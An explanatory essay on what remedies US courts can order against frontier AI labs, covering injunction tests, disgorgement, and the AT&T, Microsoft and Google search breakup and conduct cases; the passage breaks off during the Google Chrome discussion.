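# What courts can realistically order once an AI company is deployed at scale

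## What a court can order, and what changes when millions depend on the product

A remedy is what a court orders after finding that someone broke the law. Lawyers call the finding itself liability, and the two are separate decisions. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a Supreme Court patent case, that "the creation of a right is distinct from the provision of remedies". In a large case, the judge often hears new evidence before choosing a remedy, and a plaintiff who has won on liability may still get very little.

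The choice becomes difficult when people outside the courtroom rely on what the defendant sells. US judges have faced that problem with a telephone monopoly, an operating system, a search engine and an electricity utility. They now face it with frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. More than a billion people use AI, hospitals and banks have built the models into their own software, and plaintiffs have sued AI companies over copyright, competition and harm to users. When a lab loses such a suit, the judge has to decide how much of the order's burden should fall on people who did nothing wrong.

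### Paying for a loss and giving up a gain

The most common remedy is damages, which is money for a loss. Justice Neil Gorsuch described the aim in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) as leaving the plaintiff as well off as if the wrong had never happened. Until 1875, England's common-law courts awarded damages, while separate courts of equity could order a person to act or to stop acting when money was not an adequate remedy. US federal courts merged the two procedures in 1938, so one judge now handles both, but the distinction still affects who decides. A defendant facing a claim for damages can usually demand a jury, while the judge alone decides, with wide discretion, whether to grant equitable orders such as injunctions and forced sales.

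Fines are punishments paid to the state. Equity courts traditionally refused to impose them, and a defendant can demand a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial-markets regulator, seeks a fine.

Disgorgement, an order to give up profits made by breaking the law, has never fitted neatly into this scheme. In the leading case, *Liu v. SEC* (2020), a couple had run a fraudulent investment fund. Lower courts approved an $8 million fine and ordered the couple to hand over the entire $27 million at issue, as the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported. According to SCOTUSblog, they allowed no deduction for the legitimate costs of running the enterprise. The Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the SEC's power to seek disgorgement, but held that the award cannot exceed the wrongdoer's net profits and must be for the victims. The justices did not decide what happens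 when it isn't feasible to return the money to the victims.

*Sripetch*, which the Court decided on June 4, 2026, removed one obstacle for the SEC. Ongkaruck Sripetch had run frauds involving at least 20 penny-stock companies, and the SEC wanted more than $4.1 million from him. He objected that the SEC had not shown that any investor lost money, but the Court held unanimously that it did not have to. Gorsuch relied on old cases unrelated to the stock market. In one, a Kentucky man sold tours of a cave, about a third of which lay under his neighbor's land. The neighbor had no way into the cave and had lost nothing from the tours, but the court still gave him a third of the profits.

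People whose data a company has used without permission are often in that neighbor's position, because the company has violated their rights without causing a loss they can measure. *Sripetch* concerns securities statutes and does not settle what a court may do in a privacy or copyright case. But its reasoning rests on general equity cases, so plaintiffs in other fields will probably cite it.

For a frontier lab, the net-profit limit may matter more. If a product brings in billions of dollars but its maker spends more than that on chips, electricity and staff, there may be no net profit to give up. The outcome would depend largely on which costs a judge accepts as legitimate. A judge might treat the cost of training a model on unlawfully obtained data as an ordinary business expense or as part of the wrong.

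The sums can still be large. Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026), in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, put the SEC's orders for disgorgement and interest at $10.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, though a large share came from a single long-running case. They also think the Court may soon consider disgorgement again. Justice Thomas argued in a separate opinion in *Sripetch* that Congress turned disgorgement into a legal remedy when it amended the statute after *Liu*. If a majority agreed, defendants would have a right to a jury in disgorgement cases too.

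### The orders and their names

The table below lists the main orders, with the procedural devices that surround them. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A court order to do something or to stop doing it | A judge forbids a lab to offer a companion chatbot to children. |
| Conduct remedy ("behavioral remedy" in many court papers) | An order that leaves ownership alone and sets rules for behavior | A lab keeps its app store but must admit rival models on equal terms. |
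| Structural remedy | An order that changes who owns or controls a business | A cloud company must give up its controlling stake in a lab. |
| Divestiture | A forced sale or spin-off of part of a company | A lab must sell its coding-tool subsidiary. |
| Unwinding | Reversal of a completed transaction | Two labs that merged last year must separate again. |
| Consent decree | A settlement that a court enters as its own order | A lab settles a privacy suit by promising yearly audits, and the judge signs the promise as an order. |
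| Monitor | An outside person or body that checks obedience and reports on it | An auditor inspects a lab's deletion records every quarter. |
| Technical committee | A monitor made up of technical experts | Engineers test whether a lab's data feed gives rivals what the order promised. |
| Disgorgement | An order to give up profits made by breaking the law | A lab that deceived its subscribers hands over the profit on those subscriptions. |
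| Model deletion ("algorithmic disgorgement") | An order to destroy a trained AI model | A lab must erase a face-recognition model that it trained on photographs taken without consent. |
| Carve-out | An exception that lets named users keep a product | Emergency dispatchers keep a model that everyone else loses. |
| Wind-down period | Time before an order takes effect, so that users can move | Customers get 90 days to switch to another supplier. |
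| Stay | A pause on an order, usually during an appeal | An appeals court lets sales continue until it has ruled. |
| Contempt | A finding that someone disobeyed a court order | A judge fines a lab for each day that it goes on selling a banned model. |

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that make it work, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. Deleting the company's copy therefore doesn't remove copies that others already have. Machine unlearning is a set of techniques meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without fully retraining it. Where it works well enough, a judge might be able to order unlearning instead of deleting the whole model.

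### When a judge will grant an injunction

MercExchange held a patent on a method for running an electronic marketplace. It tried to license the patent to eBay, the talks failed, and it sued. A jury found that eBay had infringed and that damages were appropriate. MercExchange also wanted an injunction, but the trial judge refused, largely because MercExchange was willing to license its patents and did not use them itself. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that a patent owner who wins should get an injunction except in unusual cases.

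The Supreme Court rejected both positions as too categorical and sent the case back, without saying which side should win. A plaintiff who wants a permanent injunction, Thomas wrote for the Court, must show four things:

1. It has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Money and the other remedies available at law cannot adequately compensate for that injury.
3. The balance of hardships between plaintiff and defendant justifies an equitable remedy.
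4. A permanent injunction would not disserve the public interest.

Thomas added that the Court had also refused to make injunctions automatic in copyright cases, which matters for AI because many of the suits against AI developers are about copyright.

Suppose a publisher proves that a lab unlawfully trained its main model on the publisher's archive, and asks the judge to take the model off the market. To show irreparable injury, the publisher might offer evidence that readers now get its reporting from the chatbot and have stopped visiting its site. The lab would reply that the publisher already licenses the archive to other AI companies at a known price, so money would be enough compensation. That argument is decent but not conclusive, because the Court in *eBay* refused to treat willingness to license as decisive in every case.

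The balance of hardships compares harm to the plaintiff with harm to the defendant, so the model's users count there only indirectly, through the refunds, broken contracts and lost revenue the lab would face if it lost them. Under the public interest factor, they count in their own right, and a judge should consider outsiders such as a hospital that would lose a working system. The public also has an interest in companies obeying the law, which may favor granting the order.

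A lab that quickly spreads an unlawful product gains more users, which strengthens its argument against an injunction. Judges can give little weight to hardship that the defendant brought on itself, and they can use a carve-out or a wind-down period to protect users while still ruling against the company. The US government asked for a carve-out for its own users in the BlackBerry patent dispute.

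The justices in *eBay* agreed on the test but disagreed about how often it should produce an injunction. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for three of them, noted that courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases since at least the early 19th century. In his view, an infringer who only pays damages can often keep using the invention against its owner's wishes. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four, thought that newer cases could differ. If the invention is a small part of a large product and the owner wants the threat of an injunction mainly as leverage over the price, he wrote, damages may well be enough. Kennedy's description fits many claims against AI developers fairly closely, because any one plaintiff's work is usually a tiny part of what a model learned from. It fits less well when the complaint is about the whole product, such as a chatbot that harms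 its users.

*eBay* was a suit between private companies, and its four-part test does not always apply in full when the government sues. If a statute authorizes the government to seek an injunction, many courts do not require separate proof of irreparable injury. In government antitrust cases, the argument is mostly about what will restore competition. Public dependence still comes up in these cases, but as part of other legal questions.

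### Many users, and users who cannot leave

A frontier lab in late 2026 reaches people by several routes, and an order to stop would land differently on each.

The most visible form of the product is the consumer app. Someone who loses one chatbot can usually open another the same evening, though they lose some saved conversations and have to change a few habits. Businesses more often use an application programming interface, or API, a connection through which their own software sends requests to the model and receives the answers. A bank might use one to sort customers' letters. Its engineers will have written instructions to suit one model and tested the results. A different model may sort the letters differently when given the same instructions, so the bank can switch, but it has to repeat the testing.

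Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft also resell labs' models to their own customers. These customers may have a contract only with the cloud provider, and may learn of a court order only when the service stops. Government agencies buy from labs, cloud providers and contractors who build models into other products. Agencies often need a security approval before they can use a replacement, so switching may take months even if the replacement is equally good.

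The danger of withdrawing a product depends largely on whether its users have a workable alternative, so a large number of users does not by itself make withdrawal dangerous. A billion people with a decent alternative would be inconvenienced, while one hospital network that has tested its triage software with a single model, and has no staff to do triage by hand, could suffer real harm. Size does matter if a very large service closes overnight. Even if any one customer could switch easily, all of them would turn to the remaining suppliers at the same time, and those suppliers might not have enough computing capacity to serve them.

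A judge weighing the public interest would want to know how many customers have a second supplier, how long switching takes, and how much spare capacity competitors have. A user count shows none of this, and the lab, which holds much of the evidence, has a strong incentive to argue that its users have no alternative.

### How an order takes effect, and how it fails

An injunction has to be specific enough to obey. *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the current text of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65, which requires every injunction to state its reasons and describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must or must not do, without referring to another document for the content. Appeals courts enforce this. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that an order telling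 a university to "preserve" its women's beach volleyball, bowling and golf teams during a lawsuit was not specific enough. The Eleventh Circuit has explained that people under an order need to know exactly what it forbids, and that an appeals court needs to know what it is reviewing.

A court order to make a chatbot "safe for children" would probably fail as too vague. An order to close a named feature to users under 18 by a fixed date has a better chance. Orders about what a model may write are harder to draft, because a lab can make a forbidden kind of answer rarer but cannot guarantee that it never appears. A judge might do better to order a procedure, such as a filter and a monthly test with a stated pass mark, than a result.

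Rule 65 also limits who must obey an injunction. It binds the parties, their officers, employees and lawyers, and anyone else in "active concert or participation" with them, if they have actual notice of it. A cloud provider that knows of the order and keeps reselling the model on the lab's behalf could well be bound. A stranger who downloaded the weights a year earlier and runs them independently probably would not be.

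Timing can decide whether an order has any effect. Under *Rule 62. Stay of Proceedings to Enforce a Judgment*, the winner of a money judgment generally has to wait 30 days before collecting. An injunction takes effect at once, even if the defendant appeals, unless a court orders otherwise, so a company that wants to delay one has to ask for a stay. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a man fighting removal from the United States, Chief Justice Roberts explained that stays are allowed because "No court can make time stand still" and a ruling on appeal may come too late to help. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2009) lists the considerations: whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay would substantially harm others with an interest in the case, and where the public interest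 lies.

The court therefore considers the interests of a lab's users again when the lab asks for a stay, which would pause the order during the appeal. If the order stays in force and the lab later wins, customers will have rebuilt their systems for nothing. If the court pauses the order for a year or two, the lab may retire the model before the appeal ends, and an order upheld on appeal would then apply to a product that is no longer sold.

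A company that disobeys an order in force risks contempt, which became the central issue in Epic Games' suit against Apple. Under Rule 70, if a party fails to perform a specific act on time, the court may also appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense. This suits acts such as signing over shares or delivering a file, but it would be much less useful for retraining a model, which few outsiders have the staff or computers to do.

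Judges don't have the time, or usually the engineering knowledge, to supervise complicated orders themselves. *Rule 53* lets a judge appoint a master (lawyers often say "special master"), an outsider who carries out defined tasks for the court. A judge can appoint one for work after trial only if the parties consent or if no available judge or magistrate judge of the district can handle the matter effectively and in time. The committee that revised the rule in 2003 thought a master appropriate "when a complex decree requires complex policing", particularly where a party has been resistant. A master may investigate but can only recommend a finding of contempt, and the judge decides disputed facts afresh unless the parties agree to a more limited review. The parties normally pay the master, and a party whose unreasonable behavior made the appointment necessary can have to pay most of the bill.

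Masters must also meet the same conflict-of-interest standard as judges, unless the parties waive it with the court's approval. That could make it difficult to appoint one in an AI case, since many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for a lab or own shares in one. But a monitor doesn't have to be a master. The parties can provide for a monitor in a consent decree, or the judge can do so in the final judgment. Technical committees were created in both the Microsoft case and the Google search case.

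A court can also appoint a receiver, who has more power than any monitor and takes charge of property or a whole business, to run or preserve it in place of the owners. Under Rule 66, a receiver must follow the historical practice of the federal courts, and after the appointment only a court order can end the case. Appointing a receiver for a frontier lab would be an extreme step. The receiver would control the lab's bank accounts, computers and model weights, but the researchers would be free to resign.

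## AT&T and Microsoft: one breakup carried out, one overturned

Two cases come up in most American debates about breaking up technology companies. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone service, gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 under a consent decree. In 2000 a trial judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court vacated the order in 2001, before the company had been split.

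### How AT&T gave up its local companies

AT&T owned 22 local telephone companies outright, along with a long-distance division, the equipment maker Western Electric and a research arm, Bell Labs. Together they were known as the Bell System. Gilroy (1984), in *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture*, counted almost one million employees, 87 million lines and about $150 billion in assets, which made AT&T the largest corporation in the world.

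The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. Long-distance rivals such as MCI needed AT&T's local lines to reach their customers, and complained that the local companies favored AT&T's own long-distance division. William Baxter, who took over the department's Antitrust Division in 1981, wanted to separate the local networks from the businesses in which rivals could compete. He regarded the local networks as natural monopolies, meaning that one company could run them more cheaply than several.

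According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the Defense Department warned in a paper that a breakup would threaten military communications, and a task force from several cabinet departments recommended that President Reagan drop the case. Baxter went ahead anyway. Midway through the trial, in September 1981, Judge Harold Greene refused to dismiss the suit and wrote that the government's evidence showed violations over a long period. AT&T's managers now feared losing the case and, above all, losing Western Electric. They also wanted to escape a 1956 consent decree that kept AT&T out of the computer business. In January 1982 they agreed to give up the local companies, and the government agreed to lift that restriction.

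The Tunney Act, a federal statute, requires a judge to find that such a settlement is in the public interest. Greene could only accept or reject it, but he told the parties he would reject it unless they made ten changes, which they did. The decree he entered, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), gave AT&T six months to submit a plan and 18 months in all to complete the separation.

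The decree gave each piece of shared equipment, such as a switch, to whichever of AT&T and the local company used it more, and let the other lease capacity. It forbade joint ownership. About 77% of the assets and 60 to 70% of the employees went to the local companies, which AT&T grouped under seven regional holding companies. AT&T kept the telephones it had installed in customers' homes and offices, and virtually all the people who serviced them, according to *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1983). The standing supply and service contracts between the two sides ended, but until September 1987 AT&T had to give the local companies research, manufacturing and other support on request. Shareholders received one share in each of the seven new companies for every ten AT&T shares they held, so nobody had to find a buyer.

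Even with an agreed plan, a judge had to settle many engineering and financial questions. The decree entitled rival carriers to connections equal to AT&T's. Greene (1983), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, accepted connections that differed technically as long as customers noticed no difference, because identical ones would have required rebuilding much of the local networks. AT&T estimated that equal access would cost $2.47 billion, and Greene ordered it to cover any of that cost the local companies had not recovered from long-distance carriers by 1994. He also decided which company should own a particular switch in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

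The split took effect on January 1, 1984, but Greene supervised the decree for another twelve years. It barred the local companies from selling long-distance service, providing information services or manufacturing equipment. The companies repeatedly asked the court to lift these restrictions, which the decree allowed if they could show that they would not use their monopoly to impede competition. In *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture* (1989), Baxter complained that the arrangement had created "two regulators rather than one", since the Federal Communications Commission still regulated the industry too. After Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Greene terminated the decree and dismissed the pending motions in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (1996).

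### Why a service everyone relied on could be split

The AT&T breakup depended heavily on the company's consent. Charles Brown, the chairman who made the deal, recalled that the talks became easy once the Justice Department learned AT&T would accept a decree that let it carry out the separation itself. The people who understood the network therefore drew up the plan. A company that opposed the split could have contested the assignment of every building and switch.

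AT&T consented under pressure, though. Brown called divestiture "the least worst" of the alternatives. Government lawyers had also been drafting a long set of conduct rules, which Brown's side called the "quagmires". These would have restricted even conversations between Bell Labs and Western Electric. AT&T preferred losing the local companies to accepting these rules. It also got to choose what to give up, and kept the parts its managers valued most.

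The local companies already existed as units, each with its own territory, and most of each company's network could keep serving the same customers with the same staff. The boundaries were still messy, because some switches handled both local and long-distance calls and some employees did both kinds of work. But the planners mostly adjusted existing boundaries, which is much easier than drawing new ones.

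AT&T also had almost exactly two years after the settlement to prepare for the split, and the local companies then had until September 1986 to phase in equal connections for rival carriers.

Telephone service continued, but local customers paid more, because AT&T had used long-distance profits to hold down local bills. Brown had predicted that local rates would rise by 8 to 10% a year for four or five years, and said in 1989 that they had risen by about that much, while long-distance rates had fallen sharply. The Federal Judicial Center adds that customers reported less satisfaction with their service. Several of the regional companies later merged, and one of them bought AT&T itself in 2005.

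### The order to split Microsoft

The federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. Windows had a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers, partly because developers wrote most of their programs for it. Netscape's web browser and Sun's Java were what the case called middleware, software that runs on an operating system and lets developers build other programs on top of it. If enough developers had written for middleware instead of Windows, users could have switched operating systems more easily. The courts found that Microsoft had used contracts and product design to prevent this.

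On April 28, 2000, the plaintiffs in *U.S. v. Microsoft* proposed splitting the company into an operating systems company, with Windows, and an applications company, with everything else, including Office and the Internet Explorer browser. Microsoft asked for time to gather evidence and for a full trial on the remedy. It named 23 witnesses, including an economist prepared to testify that the split would triple the price of Windows. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson thought testimony about the future would be of little use. He declared that no further proceedings were required, and on June 7, less than six weeks after the proposal, he ordered the split.

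The federal appeals court in Washington vacated the order in June 2001 for three reasons. First, Jackson had decided disputed facts about the remedy without a hearing, and the court held that a prediction about a breakup is a factual issue like any other. Second, he had given only four paragraphs of reasons, among them that Microsoft had proved untrustworthy, and had not explained how a split would restore competition. Third, the appeals court had upheld only part of his findings on liability, so it was unclear whether he would have ordered the same remedy for the remaining violations. The judges also condemned Jackson for giving secret interviews to reporters during the case, and sent the case to a new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly.

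The appeals court told Kollar-Kotelly to reconsider a breakup and gave guidance on when one would be justified. Some readers mistakenly thought the ruling had ended any prospect of a breakup, including Buchanan (2001), who wrote in *Making Microsoft Play Nice* that it had "ruled out" a structural remedy. The court's guidance has probably influenced later cases more than the three reasons themselves.

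### The stricter causation test for a breakup

The appeals court used a lenient test of causation to decide whether Microsoft had broken the law. The plaintiffs had to show that Microsoft's conduct was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to its continued monopoly, and that Netscape's browser and Java were real, if unproven, threats. They did not have to prove that either product would have dislodged Windows. The judges reasoned that a stricter test would encourage monopolists to attack rivals earlier, before anyone could tell what those rivals might become.

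The court required stronger evidence of causation for a breakup. A breakup is meant to end the monopoly itself, which makes sense only if the illegal conduct did a lot to create or preserve it. The court took its standard from the antitrust treatise by Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp, which calls for "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the market power. Without such evidence, a judge should normally only forbid the conduct.

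This was a serious problem for the plaintiffs because Jackson himself had found too little evidence that the browser and Java would already have brought real competition if Microsoft had behaved lawfully. The appeals court had inferred the causal link, and it warned that an inference strong enough to establish liability might not justify a breakup.

Suppose a frontier lab has 70% of the market for AI coding assistants and has illegally paid large software companies not to offer competing ones. A judge could find the lab liable because such payments tend to preserve a monopoly. Before ordering the lab to sell its coding business, the judge would want evidence that the payments explain much of the 70%. If the lab's share were far lower among customers who were free to choose, that would help the plaintiffs argue for a sale. If those customers chose the lab's product just as often, the judge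 would probably ban the payments and leave the company intact.

A monopolist that destroys a young rival also destroys the best evidence of what the rival would have become. That uncertainty counts against the monopolist at the liability stage, but under this test it helps the monopolist at the remedy stage. The difference is defensible, because a mistaken breakup can hurt customers who had no part in the violation. Still, it makes a breakup hardest to obtain when a company acts early, which matters in a field as young as AI. Two judges have since applied the test to Google and refused to order the main sales that the government wanted.

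The appeals court also doubted whether Microsoft could be divided sensibly. Courts had mostly used divestiture to undo mergers, where they could split a company back into the firms that had combined. Microsoft said it had grown without mergers and had a single sales force, basic research organization and product support organization. Splitting the company might therefore mean duplicating every department. The judges compared Microsoft to a shoe-machinery manufacturer that made all its machines at one plant, which a court had declined to divide in 1953 for that reason.

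### What Microsoft had to do instead

The Justice Department dropped its request for a breakup and settled, together with nine states. Kollar-Kotelly approved the consent decree in November 2002 and imposed almost the same terms for the states that had refused to join. *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2002) forbade Microsoft to retaliate against computer makers that sold or promoted competing software. Microsoft had to license Windows to the 20 largest computer makers on uniform terms, and let computer makers and users hide its middleware and make a competitor's the default. It also had to disclose the interfaces its own middleware used to work with Windows. These duties were to last five years.

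Most of the trouble came from a further duty, which required Microsoft to license, on reasonable terms, the communications protocols that Windows computers used to exchange information with Microsoft's servers. The idea was that competing server software might one day threaten Windows as Netscape's browser once had.

A technical committee of three software experts monitored Microsoft's compliance. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Members served 30-month terms at Microsoft's expense, had a permanent office on its campus, and could interview staff and study the source code of Windows. They could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the year before joining, and could not work for either for two years after leaving. The committee reported to the plaintiffs every six months. However, its members could not testify, and nobody could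 use its findings as evidence in an enforcement proceeding, so the plaintiffs would have had to prove a violation with evidence of their own.

Everyone involved had expected usable protocol documentation by February 2003. But *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case* (Page and Childers, 2009) reports that Microsoft had never formally documented the protocols, even for its own engineers. It delivered 5,000 pages in August 2002, and the committee tested the documentation by trying to build working software from it. Problems accumulated faster than Microsoft could fix them, and in 2006 it agreed to rewrite much of the material. The new version was more than 25,000 pages long. The staff working at least partly on compliance grew from 10 in July 2003 to 630 in January 2008.

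Microsoft does not seem to have been stalling. Kollar-Kotelly called the company "overwhelmingly cooperative", though she also called the delay inexcusable and blamed Microsoft alone for it. The parties agreed in 2006 to extend the protocol duty. In January 2008, at the request of a group of states and over the federal government's objection, she extended most of the other duties to November 2009. The parties later agreed to keep the surviving duties in force until May 12, 2011. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Microsoft Consent Decree Expires* (2011) reported that the judgment formally ended that day.

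People still disagree about whether the decree helped competition. *Microsoft DOJ Antitrust Chapter Reaching Close* (Kolakowski, 2011) reports that the Justice Department credited it with changing the competitive landscape. Microsoft did face more competition by 2011, when people were doing much of their computing on the web and on phones. But new technology could have produced much of that competition without a decree, and the department had an interest in claiming success.

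The protocol duty has a weaker record. Page and Childers report that there were only four licensees one year after the first documentation appeared, and that the number remained low even after Microsoft waived royalties and expanded technical support. They think the court made two mistakes. It imposed a duty that remedied no proven violation, without evidence that many companies wanted the protocols, and it then demanded near-perfect documentation instead of asking whether real developers could use what they had. The low demand supports the first criticism fairly well. It is weaker evidence for the second, because developers might have shown more interest in 2003 if the documentation had been usable.

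### The dispute over whether breakups are manageable

Many judges and scholars think breakups are beyond a court's competence. Hovenkamp, co-author of the treatise that supplied the causation test, has warned that breaking up an integrated digital platform can leave its users worse off. He generally prefers narrower orders, such as requiring the platform to work with competitors' products. Microsoft planned to call Robert Crandall, a Brookings Institution economist, to testify that past breakups had failed to lower prices or increase output. *Antitrust Divestiture in Network Industries*, co-written by Sidak, who had been a consultant to Microsoft, argued that the government should question whether a case is worth bringing if it cannot be sure of a suitable remedy.

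Rory Van Loo, a law professor, takes the opposite view in *In Defense of Breakups* (2020). He points out that large companies regularly sell or spin off divisions for their own business reasons, so managers, bankers and lawyers have plenty of practice at it. Hanley, who writes for a group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, goes further in *Antitrust Liability Obligates Structural Change* and argues that judges have a duty to restructure monopolists. Hanley blames decades of weak enforcement for a loss of skill in designing breakups and dismisses the Microsoft decree as "paltry".

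Van Loo's comparison is strong evidence that breakups are feasible, but companies choose which divisions to spin off, and they presumably choose ones that separate easily. A court has to start from the violation, and the part it most wants to separate may be the most entangled with the rest of the business. The AT&T breakup partly answers the sceptics, because it was enormous and the telephones kept working. It also weakens the claim that a breakup ends the court's involvement. Greene's long supervision came mostly from rules about which businesses the separated companies could enter, which were conduct remedies attached to a structural one. Baxter thought a firmer decree would have avoided the problem, but the local companies had strong reasons to keep testing the limits, however firm they were.

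The conduct decree also left the court with a lot of work. It lasted eight and a half years and ran behind schedule even with a cooperative defendant, a resident committee and hundreds of engineers.

### Analysis: where a court could divide a frontier lab

No court has divided a frontier lab, so any answer must be inferred from these two cases. The most plausible splits would separate model development from cloud computing and chips, and from consumer apps.

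Cloud and chip businesses are the closest equivalent to AT&T's local telephone companies. Google, for example, designs AI chips, rents out computing power and trains its own models. Its cloud business already has outside customers, prices and contracts, so it could sell computing power to a separated model developer in much the same way. A judge would need to guarantee that supply for some years, as the AT&T decree guaranteed technical support until 1987, because the developer could not train models or serve its users without it. A lab that rents most of its computing power from others has little cloud or chip business to separate, so the judge would be dealing with contracts and minority shareholdings instead.

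Separating the consumer app would resemble the split Jackson ordered. An app company could buy access to the model through an API, as many independent companies do, and its users might notice little at first, but the separation would become harder over time. Labs tune their models for their own apps and can learn from how people use them, so a judge would have to decide who gets the conversation data and whether users must consent to the transfer. The app company might also be unable to pay for its computing. Greene dealt with a similar risk by limiting how much debt the local telephone companies could carry, but those companies had steady revenue from regulated rates.

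Model development itself would be very hard to divide, because a lab may have only one main research group, one body of training code and one set of computers large enough for its biggest training runs. In that respect, a lab looks more like Microsoft or the shoe-machinery plant than like AT&T.

But model weights, unlike a plant, can be copied. A judge could order the lab to license its weights to several competitors for a reasonable fee while it keeps its own copy, so no existing user loses the service. Compulsory licensing could replace a sale in some cases. Because licensing wouldn't change ownership, the lab would have a weaker argument that the stricter causation test applies, although the license would still have to fit the violation.

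The government made a similar choice in 1956, when it dropped its demand that AT&T sell Western Electric and settled for terms that included compulsory licensing of Bell Labs' patents. In 1974 it decided the settlement had not done enough and sued again.

Licensing a model's weights would avoid some of the difficulty with Microsoft's protocols, because the weights already exist as files. Licensees would still need the software that runs the model, instructions for using it and a lot of computing power. They would not get the researchers, and their copy might be out of date within a year unless the lab had a continuing duty to license new models. That duty would weaken the lab's incentive to build better models and keep the court involved. Security is a harder problem, since a licensee could remove the model's safeguards or fail to protect the weights from theft, and no later order could reliably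 recover every copy. A judge could reduce that risk by requiring the lab to host the model for its competitors, but the competitors would then depend on the company the order was meant to weaken.

AT&T had two years to prepare for its breakup, and its telephone switches stayed in use for many years. A lab given the same time may replace its main model several times before a breakup takes effect. A plan that assigns staff, computers and the right to future models would therefore last longer than one that divides named products, and the lab's consent would help greatly in drafting it. A lab that expected to lose might well consent, but like AT&T, it would try to keep the most valuable parts for itself.

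## Google search: a breakup refused, data sharing ordered under a technical committee

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. A year later he refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser and ordered it to share data with competitors instead. The appeals court that vacated the Microsoft breakup also reviews Mehta's rulings, so he had to apply its stricter causation test. He also had to deal with chatbots, which had begun to answer questions that people used to type into a search engine. No witness at the first trial had treated them as an immediate threat to Google.

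### How Google kept its monopoly

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and a second group of states followed in December. Google handled about 90% of US search queries for years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. Starting in September 2023, Mehta heard nine weeks of evidence without a jury. He concluded that "Google is a monopolist" and had broken the law to remain one.

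The violation was a set of contracts under which Google paid phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make its search engine the default. Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), which explains his choice of remedy, puts these payments at more than $26 billion in 2021. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. The contracts were exclusive, on paper or in practice, so other search engines could not get the best positions on phones and in browsers.

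A search engine improves by recording what people search for and how they respond to the results. Competitors without default positions received fewer queries, so their results improved more slowly and attracted fewer users and less advertising. Google could spend its advertising profits on the next round of default contracts.

### What each side asked for

Google proposed a three-year ban on exclusive contracts and said it had already removed the offending terms from its existing ones. The plaintiffs asked Mehta for a judgment lasting up to ten years that would make Google sell Chrome, stop nearly all payments for default positions and share data with competitors. They also wanted to leave open a later sale of Android, Google's operating system for phones.

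Mehta held a 15-day trial on these proposals in 2025 and ruled on September 2. He thought Google's proposal was too weak, because the company would keep the data, quality and revenue it had gained partly through the contracts. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Apple had to pick what was best for its customers, which was still Google. But Mehta approached the plaintiffs' list with what he called "a healthy dose of humility". He wrote that looking into the future was "[n]ot exactly a judge's forte" and that he had no expertise in the search business or AI engineering.

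### Why Google kept Chrome

Chrome uses Google as its default search engine, and that default accounts for 20% of all US searches. A new owner could have chosen a different default. Tasneem Chipty, the plaintiffs' economist, estimated that a sale would shift 7% of the market from Google to its rivals. Google had not broken the law by owning Chrome or by making its own search engine the default there, but Mehta accepted that a sale was not ruled out, because the Supreme Court has upheld forced sales of lawfully acquired property.

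The plaintiffs failed the causation test, however. Mehta thought the evidence strongly suggested that the contracts had contributed significantly to the monopoly. But Google had also kept its users by lawful means, including the best search results, steady innovation and a well-known brand. After two trials, he could not find that enough of its dominance came from illegal conduct to justify a forced sale.

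It is debatable whether Mehta needed such a strict test. The appeals court had applied it to a breakup meant to end a monopoly, and he acknowledged that selling Chrome would not do that. He treated the sale as a structural remedy because the plaintiffs had done so from the start. A future plaintiff who wants a fairly small sale might do better to argue for a lower standard. A lower standard would probably not have changed the result here, because Mehta had several other objections.

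The judge said the plaintiffs had not shown that conduct remedies would fail unless Google sold Chrome. The illegal contracts did not cover Chrome's own default, and his earlier ruling was about control of that setting, a much narrower matter than ownership of the browser. More than 80% of Chrome's monthly users live outside the United States, while the case concerned only the US market.

Mehta also expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky." Chrome does not run as a separate business. Google's staff and computers handle its sign-in, data storage and security, and Chrome uses private Google APIs for translation, automatic updates and warnings about dangerous websites. Much of this evidence came from two witnesses who were not neutral, Parisa Tabriz, the Google executive in charge of Chrome, and Jason Nieh, a computer scientist who testified for Google. The plaintiffs replied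 that a new owner could recreate these services or get access to them, much as AT&T's former local companies could still call on AT&T for support. Mehta doubted this and thought users would get a worse browser.

A frontier lab could offer similar evidence if a judge considered ordering it to sell its chatbot app, which relies on the lab's data centers, account systems and security staff. The plaintiff would need its own engineers to show how the app could run after the sale.

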